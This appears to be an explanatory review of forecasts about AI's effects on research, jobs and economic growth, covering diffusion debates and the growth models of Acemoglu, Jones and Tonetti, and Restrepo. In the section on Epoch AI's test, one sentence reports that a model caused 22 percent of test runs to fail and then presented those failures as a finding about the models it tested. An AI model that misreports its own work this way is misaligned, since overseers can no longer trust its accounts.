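If Cotra is right about algorithms, Anthropic has already reached the multiplier that OpenBrain has around the start of 2027 in the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered this several months ahead of the scenario. This is the best evidence so far that research is changing first, but it does not refute Erdil and Barnett, who thought a software loop might start and then run short of computing power. A doubling that lasts a year is compatible with both the scenario and their forecast, but a further rise to ten or twenty times without much more computing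 power would be hard to reconcile with their forecast.

AI companies' products better fit Erdil and Barnett's prediction that developers would earn more from ordinary office tasks than from brilliant research assistants. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, advertises help with online forms, customer records and calendars. But Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Companies can sell the same model for office work and use it to speed up their own research, so their advertising is weak evidence of whether office work or research will change first.

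In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) expect AI's effects to become more uneven, because the best models already cost too much to use for many tasks. Their benchmark covers fields including chip design, finance and AI self-improvement, but not government or real estate.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs by giving six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. But a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22 percent of runs produced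 no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

A November test of newer models gave the same result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of general capability. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that research takes much more than reasoning. It doesn't show that ordinary jobs will change first, because the models also fell short on graphic design. They did better at clearly defined tasks, and Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

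The test measured AI working alone, but METR studied a company where people and AI work together. A researcher who throws away nine of an AI's ten ideas may still save months with the tenth. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain speeds up in this way for a year before AI can do all of its programming. Erdil and Barnett's prediction about order, however, concerns when AI takes over research completely. AI could therefore make AI research several times faster before it transforms most other jobs, and still replace many office workers before it replaces all researchers.

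## The case that change spreads slowly and unevenly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect employers in much of the economy to take decades to adopt AI after it becomes able to do their work. People who hold the all-at-once or research-first view usually expect adoption within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they think AI will change society as those did, through many separate decisions by people and organisations, and at different speeds in different sectors.

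### Four stages between a new model and a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the wider economy into four stages. The diffusion lag is the total delay between AI being able to do something and most organisations using it to do that. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
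|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Limited computing power; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the AI reliable; knowledge that organisations never wrote down |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Learning what the product does well; changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Changing laws, job roles and the structure of organisations |

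The argument doesn't depend on slow progress in methods. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

They accept that more general methods make some products easier to build. Language models, for example, make it almost trivial to build a translation app. But social media recommendation systems also use increasingly general models, and companies still surround those models with up to a million lines of ordinary code.

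AI learns faster in games than in the real world, especially where real-world mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more conditions and collect better data for the next version. That took more than two decades because developers could not speed up the learning by putting unsafe cars on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the underlying problem that an AI can often do a task but can't yet do it reliably enough for people to use it.

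They expect developers to go through this kind of loop separately in each sector and, for complex work, in each organisation. For example, much of what an insurer's staff know about handling claims is not written down, and privacy rules may stop the insurer from sharing its records with an AI company. Their main disagreement with Amodei is that they think a bank and a hospital that receive the same new model would each have to find out where it fails.

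The last two stages depend on users. People have to change how they work, which they do slowly but fairly predictably. Organisations may also need new rules or the agreement of many other parties, which is much less predictable. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even AGI would not automate a large part of the economy all at once. They expect people to move on to tasks that machines don't yet do, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

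The four stages explain why there should be a delay, but not how long it will last. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their basic claim almost tautological, since few people would deny that a technology has to be used before it changes anything. The claim that the delay will last decades needs separate support. For this, they point to how slowly institutions have adopted AI for important decisions and how slowly earlier general-purpose technologies spread.

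### Old statistics in high-stakes decisions

In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to help institutions make decisions about them. A court might use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a child welfare agency might use it to estimate the risk of abuse. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression, which combines a few facts about a person into a score. Few use more complex machine learning, and none use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

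Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave in conditions its developers did not test. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

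This is good evidence that institutions can ignore new methods for decades, but not that they lose much by doing so. If a transformer predicts reoffending only slightly better than regression does, a court has little reason to switch, and we can't infer much from its choice about how long it would take to adopt a tool that saved half its staff's time. All 50 systems also make predictions about individuals, so they are weak evidence about how quickly institutions would adopt language models for drafting, bookkeeping and programming.

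### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from "The Dynamo and the Computer," a 1990 paper by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. Computers were widespread by then but had done little for measured productivity. David argued that the same had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power.

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. *The Productivity Paradox*, summarizing David's paper, notes that electricity still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1900. The share did not reach half until the 1920s, about 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Productivity also began to rise quickly in that decade.

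The delay came largely from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Builders stacked the machines on several floors around the engine. Each machine's position depended on the shafts as well as the order of the work.

The first factory owners to try electricity put an electric motor where the steam engine had been, kept the shafts and belts, and gained almost nothing. Others then added several motors, each driving a group of machines through the existing shafts. This helped somewhat, but the old equipment often stayed in place as idle capacity. The factory then had more capital for each unit it produced, which lowered its measured productivity.

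The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor, called unit drive. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and repair one machine without stopping the others. Workers also had more freedom in how they did their jobs, so owners had to hire and train people differently. Nobody knew in advance how best to run such a factory, so industries had to experiment.

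Most owners had good reasons to wait. Their steam-powered plants still worked, and scrapping them would have been unprofitable. The best electric factories appeared first in industries such as tobacco, metal goods and transport equipment, where demand was growing so quickly that firms were building new plants anyway. Elsewhere, owners waited for their old buildings to wear out. Electric motors were on sale to every manufacturer at the same time, yet some industries changed many years before others.

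*Computer and Dynamo*, David's longer essay on the same theme, draws an explicit parallel between electricity and computers. He later answered sceptics who thought the two had spread in unrelated ways. But electrification is a single case, and its slowest part was replacing buildings, which AI seldom requires.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call a general version of this pattern the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms first have to invest in things such as new procedures, staff training and better-organised data. Official statistics include the cost of this work but mostly omit what it creates. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first and later rises steeply, like the letter J.

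Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces goods worth $10 million a year. It then assigns ten workers to redesign its work around AI, and its output of goods falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, but if the redesign is worth $1 million, the firm has really produced as much as before. Once the ten return to their normal jobs, the firm produces $12 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from the low point, although the true improvement is only 20 percent. The statistics therefore understate the technology's benefits during the investment and overstate productivity growth afterwards.

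The J-curve means that weak productivity figures in the first years are poor evidence that AI will have little effect. They are equally poor evidence of a coming boom, since a firm that wastes money on a useless redesign has the same dip. The model also doesn't specify how long the dip lasts. If reorganising an office around AI takes three years, the upturn could come within the period Amodei has in mind, but if it takes thirty, change will be as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

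### Slow everywhere, or fast in one place at a time

If AI takes decades to change the economy, every occupation might change gradually, or individual occupations might change quickly but at different times. Guy Berger, who writes about the US labour market, expects the latter. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he predicts "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions" over years and probably decades.

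National statistics can look the same whether occupations all shrink slowly together or shrink quickly a few at a time. If 20 occupations of equal size each lose half their jobs to AI steadily over the next 40 years, each loses 1.25 percent of its original jobs a year, and employers could probably manage most of that by not replacing people who retire or leave. If each occupation instead loses those jobs within five years, with the declines spread evenly over the 40 years, an average of two or three occupations are shrinking at any one time. Total losses per year are the same, but workers in a shrinking occupation see 10 percent of its original jobs disappear each year.

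Staggered disruption is harder on the people affected but easier on the economy as a whole, because those people might find work in the 17 or 18 of the 20 occupations that are not shrinking. Berger expects many workers to face declining pay and costly moves, but he is "reasonably confident" that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 that lasts longer. He also expects more of the disruption to come from tasks changing within jobs than from people moving between jobs.

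Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting delay better support change that reaches sectors at different times than change that is slow everywhere. The risk of harmful errors, strict rules and unwritten knowledge hold back AI adoption in some kinds of work far more than in others. A bad translation of a product listing does little harm, while a missed case of sepsis can kill. In their essay, they named translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Their forecast that change will take decades applies most clearly to work where errors can do serious harm, so a collapse in one low-risk occupation would not refute it.

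The staggered view is comforting only if the transitions are far apart. If they fell within five years of each other instead of forty, workers would be in much the same position as under the all-at-once view. Berger gives a list of judgements, not a model, and doesn't estimate the gaps between transitions. He advises against trusting confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

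In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) suggests that the AI revolution, now less than five years old, could take even longer, perhaps a century. He argues that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions, and that most people have not yet received any very tangible new goods from AI.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. A doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing, without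 the hospital deciding anything. Because a language model can take instructions much as a junior colleague does, people can fit it into their existing work. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two sides' figures for doctors differ so much that they disagree about how much doctors use AI now, as well as about the future. Later adoption figures may settle more of this than further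 argument.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples partly weakens their argument. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began selecting the right kind of model automatically, and use rose dramatically. The low use that had looked like slow human habit was partly due to an awkward menu, which OpenAI could fix in one release. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it feels much faster than it is because people must decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it.

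The comparison with electricity may overstate how long AI will take to spread. Factory owners had to learn how to organise a new kind of factory and wait for old buildings to wear out. An office that adopts AI also has to learn how to reorganise, but it mostly avoids the wait for buildings. If that wait accounted for most of electricity's 40-year lag, AI's lag could be far shorter.

AI might also shorten the learning. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to redesign the job. The AI Futures Project expects highly capable AI to help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also rejects the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from self-driving cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars have taken may reflect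 how inefficiently current AI learns from experience, which developers could improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. This is convincing for some limits: a better model can't get five years of drug trial results in a month, and a legislature may refuse to change a law however well an AI drafts the amendment. It is less convincing for unwritten knowledge, because an AI that watched a claims department work for a few weeks might learn much of what its staff never wrote down, and could then put it in a training manual for others.

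Start-ups could also out-compete organisations that refuse to change, as Amodei expects. *Lab vs. Life* adds that lightly regulated countries, or firms that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might do the same. A new firm has no old procedures to replace, just as a tobacco company building its first electric plant had no shafts and belts to write off.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that safety will still limit these firms through existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences and the fear of lawsuits. Whether that is enough probably depends on the industry. A start-up that sells marketing copy can win customers within weeks, while one that wants to treat patients needs licences and a record of treating them safely. Competition from new firms therefore strengthens the case for rapid change in some industries, but not for simultaneous change in all of them. It is also a plausible cause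 of Berger's staggered transitions.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer that AI continues the pattern of earlier inventions from the fact that its effects arrive gradually. The paper accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but a system that still needs human supervisors and one that can replace them could both spread slowly in their early years, so slow adoption today can't show which of the two AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025" is a weak test for the same reason, because many people who expect AGI to transform the economy by 2035 could agree with it.

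### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

Their forecast for jobs stayed largely the same in 2026, but they became more cautious about what could overturn it. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, though they added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) made the exception part of the main claim, calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, makes future effects look very different from past ones. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

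Narayanan also acknowledged that AI was forcing software engineers and AI researchers to adapt before lawyers or journalists, which agrees with part of the research-first view. In the abstract for a talk in May (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), he had called the automation of most intellectual work a possibility "worth taking seriously", but he still expected the effects to unfold over decades.

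In a separate essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set a limit on the slow-diffusion argument. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them about jobs, citing ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5 percent, but thought AI's dangers were far from normal. They replied that they had never based their view of those dangers on slow adoption. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change its procedures. Schools, hospitals and power grids could therefore face AI-assisted attacks in the same year, even if they took decades to adopt AI themselves.

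By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were treating the delays as something to reduce. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced STABL, a research organisation that will study the obstacles between AI's abilities and their effects on society. They still expect the speed of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also still doubt that AI can do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their tests. But they criticise people who identify an obstacle without asking how to reduce it. If clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, they want to know whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by accepting more testing by computer simulation. Reforms like that would shorten the lag in medicine without any further advance in AI, so the forecast of decades depends partly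 on how willing governments and professions are to change their rules.

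## The case that hard-to-automate tasks limit the effect

Even if every hospital, bank and school started using AI tomorrow, the tasks AI could not do might limit their output. Economists who stress these bottleneck tasks mostly measure AI's effect by economic growth, which can stay modest even when many jobs change.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which starts from Hulten's theorem. The theorem states that a small improvement in one activity raises total factor productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For example, if road haulage accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5 percent more with the same labour and capital.

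For AI, the sum needs the share of tasks that firms will automate or speed up and the average saving on each. Acemoglu took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI, weighting tasks by their economic importance. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent on the tasks it helped with. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent. The gain in total factor productivity over a decade is then

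0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Allowing for that lowered his estimate to about 0.53 percent.

The sum leaves out new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on scientific research. It estimates what the AI of 2023 could do for existing tasks in ten years, and people have often quoted it as a forecast for AI in general.

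### The same sum with larger inputs

All of Acemoglu's inputs predate AI agents that can work for hours. The exposure figure comes from ratings of what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do. The 23 percent figure comes from research on computer vision published in early 2024, when firms often had to pay for custom systems. The savings estimates come from early experiments with AI writing tools and assistants for customer support staff.

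The 23 percent figure is the most outdated, at least for programming. Anthropic's March 2026 figures imply that people already used AI for about 35 percent of the computer and mathematical tasks it could speed up. However, programmers adopt AI unusually quickly, and using it for a task doesn't prove that it saves money.

The estimated savings have held up better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so Acemoglu's worry about harder work still applies. But these studies mostly measured people working with an AI assistant, and an agent that completed a whole task alone could save nearly all the labour cost.

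The next table repeats the calculation with larger, illustrative inputs. In the middle column, AI raises output per hour by 60 percent, the top of the range in controlled trials. The same work then takes 37.5 percent less time, which lowers total costs by about 20 percent. In the last column, agents do 40 percent of all tasks with almost no human labour.

| | Acemoglu | Larger inputs | Capable agents |
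|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of all tasks affected | 4.6% | 25% | 40% |
| Cost saving on each | 14.4% | 20% | 50% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 5% | 20% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The same method can therefore support a negligible gain or one that would roughly double US economic growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel challenged Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, list other estimates that differ as widely. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual growth in labour productivity in the most exposed countries. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University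 of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise GDP by only 1.5 percent in total by 2035. The economist Alex Imas thought by March 2026 that revised national figures already showed signs of a gain, as Imas explained in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

The last column also applies Hulten's theorem to a large change, but the theorem is accurate only for small ones. Once a task costs almost nothing, reducing its cost further adds almost nothing to output. Economists need a different model to work out what happens when AI makes a large share of tasks nearly free.

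### Weak links

Economists use "O-ring" or "weak link" for production in which one poor component can ruin the whole. The first term refers to the rubber seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although almost everything else on board worked. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the idea to computers. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but he points out that its user is not 100 million times as productive. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), someone told in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to be obsolete by now. US growth, however, stayed at around 2 percent a year.

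Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had built a model of AI along these lines in 2019. In it, tasks that are essential but hard to automate can hold back growth, though growth can explode if AI takes over all production and all research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extended that work and fitted it to US data. If all tasks are equally important, output in their model is

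Y = (∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and the integral adds up all the tasks. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is one or more, an unlimited supply of some tasks is enough for unlimited output, but when it is below one, output stays finite unless every task is in unlimited supply, much as a hospital with unlimited accounting still needs nurses.

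If σ is 0.5, both exponents are easy to handle, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / ∫ (1/Yᵢ) di

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and 100 workers, with one worker on each. Every Yᵢ is 1, so output is also 1. AI then makes 50 of the tasks free and unlimited, which reduces their 1/Yᵢ to zero. If the 50 displaced workers stay where they are and contribute nothing more, output is

1 / (0.5 × 1) = 2

But if they move to the other 50 tasks, each of those has two workers, and output is

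1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4

So output doubles if the workers stay put and quadruples if they move. The economy gets the full benefit of AI only if displaced workers can find and learn the remaining jobs. If Amodei is right that they would have few jobs to move to, AI would raise output less and leave more people unemployed.

### Why the last tasks matter most

If AI makes a share β of tasks free, output rises by a factor of

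(1 / (1 − β))^(σ/(1−σ))

when workers stay put and

(1 / (1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

when they spread themselves over the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of zero, the second formula becomes 1 / (1 − β), the same ceiling as in Amodei's example of a job that AI automates in part. The table compares an elasticity of 0.5 with 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
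|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers do not move between tasks, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. The tasks not yet automated limit production, and the later step removes nine-tenths of them, while the first removes only half.

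Broad automation can therefore produce modest growth for a long time. Suppose AI made half of all tasks free over 30 years, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3. This would raise output by about 1 percent a year if workers stayed in their current tasks, and by 3.4 percent if those in automated tasks moved to the remaining ones. This growth would then stop unless AI took over more tasks, because a free task can't become any cheaper.

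Jones and Tonetti also work out some extreme cases for today's economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If everything it does became unlimited and free, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and by less with 0.3. If AI took over all work done at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

That figure is small partly because the calculation assumes that displaced office workers do no other work. If they moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs would double, and the same formula would give a rise of about 48 percent. Growth would still be far from unlimited, because the economy would be short of the buildings and machines that the remaining work needs.

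These examples are about output, but they also imply enormous disruption to work. In one, AI takes over every task done by half of the labour force, and in the other, every task done by office workers. Low GDP growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is affecting only a few occupations. A country could grow by 2 or 3 percent a year while most of its workers changed jobs.

Weak links can also make harm spread further than benefits. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link can be very costly, for example if someone uses an AI that excels at programming to hack the financial system. Shops, employers and landlords all depend on payments, so such an attack could disrupt many sectors on the same day, even if AI had automated little of their work.

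### How strong the evidence for weak links is

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being below one. Economists have mostly measured the elasticity between capital and labour, and they usually find values between 0.3 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can replace labour with capital partly by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Spending on computers is also consistent with a low elasticity. Computers' share of US business income peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing had been a good substitute for other inputs, firms should have devoted a growing share of their spending to it.

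An AI that could do any job would not necessarily raise this elasticity, which measures how well, for example, extra legal advice can make up for a shortage of housing. In the model, machines and people are already perfect substitutes within any task that both can do. AGI would remove the weak links by doing the scarce tasks itself, but those tasks would be no less necessary.

Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is less secure. They estimate that the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Their figures also imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. But they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work machines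 did in each period, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people falls to 0.1 points a year.

In one of the model's simulations of the future, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, and growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this faster version, growth takes decades to explode because automation must first reach the last weak links.

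In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that little in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, but companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that companies could add far faster than the human population grows. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

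The point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems the most damaging, because Amodei says AI developers already do this when they collect tasks that expose a model's weaknesses. It matters less where the obstacle isn't technical, since a better model doesn't remove a legal requirement that a judge sign an order. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor also expects automation to come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

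### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the task framework, considers what happens if no task is permanently beyond AI. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will keep growing without limit. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

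Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when people or machines do more of it or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He calls other work "supplementary" ("accessory" in a July 2025 draft), meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. His suggested examples are the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

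His main result is that AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. Suppose that only people grew food and AI did everything else. Other production would expand with computing power, but the food supply would not. Food would become so expensive that it would be worth using AI to farm, however much computing power that required. The price of live theatre might never rise that far, and people would keep that work because AI would be more valuable elsewhere.

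If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A (Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s))

where Q is the economy's computing power and A is the output that each unit of it produces. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computing power needed to replace one of them at the task that takes the most. The plus sign is the important part. In a weak-link economy, more machines make the remaining workers more valuable, but here people only add to what computers could produce without them.

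Wages depend on the cost of replacement. If replacing a surveyor for a year would take computing power that could otherwise produce $60,000 of goods, the surveyor earns $60,000. Doubling the economy's computing power makes the country much richer but doesn't raise that wage. People in supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

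Labour's share of income falls towards zero if computing's earnings keep growing while wages stay the same. If wages total $20 trillion and computing earns another $20 trillion, workers receive half of all income. If computing's earnings then grow to $180 trillion, workers receive a tenth.

Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they always had, so in an efficient economy their labour must be worth at least that much. This applies to workers as a whole, so an individual worker, such as a surveyor, could still take a large pay cut. The argument assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources, but workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and data centres might outbid them for both.

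Restrepo's result describes where the economy would end up but gives no date, and that end state may be a long way off. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and matching 8 billion people would take at least 80,000 times as much computing power. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, however, and an AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

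How the transition to AGI happens affects whether jobs would change together. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, firms automate the cheapest tasks first, workers move gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is AI's capabilities, firms automate each task as soon as a breakthrough makes it possible. Pay for a skill then drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that required it. Restrepo takes the dates of these breakthroughs as given, so the model allows one breakthrough to affect a hundred occupations or only one.

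### The assumptions that divide the models

| | Acemoglu | Jones and Tonetti | Restrepo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About ten years | Several decades or more | The long run, with no date |
| Work AI can do | A fifth of tasks | A growing share, perhaps never all | Everything, given enough computing |
| Main limit on output | Few tasks are worth automating | Tasks that still need people | Computing power |
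| Labour's share of income | Falls | Rises towards 100% if some tasks always need people, or falls to zero if none do | Falls to zero |

The models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Acemoglu could be right about the AI of 2023 over ten years and Restrepo about AGI in the distant future. The models differ most in how they treat the last few essential tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, nearly all income in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually goes to labour, because everything else becomes so plentiful that it costs almost nothing. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. If AI can also do those tasks, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines.

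Current data can't show whether AI will eventually master the last tasks. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not it does. Rising pay for electricians and nurses wouldn't show this either, because in both models people in essential work earn a premium while AI cannot do that work. In Restrepo's model, they lose the premium once AI can.

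Workers could do well for a long time before that point. Benjamin Jones, who worked on the 2019 model, argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that bottlenecks and falling prices could make automation good for workers as a whole. If AI made legal advice and accounting almost free, people would have more money to spend on building work and childcare, and those who did that work could charge more. As in the example of the 100 workers, this helps displaced accountants only if they can get into the jobs where pay is rising.

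### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year, above the 2 percent that official and private forecasters typically expect in the medium term.

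The 69 economists forecast modest growth without assuming that AI would stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that they gave a 47 percent chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They gave another 14 percent to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and could run a company as well as a competent chief executive. Their reasons for forecasting modest growth included sectors where human labour is a bottleneck, long delays in adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

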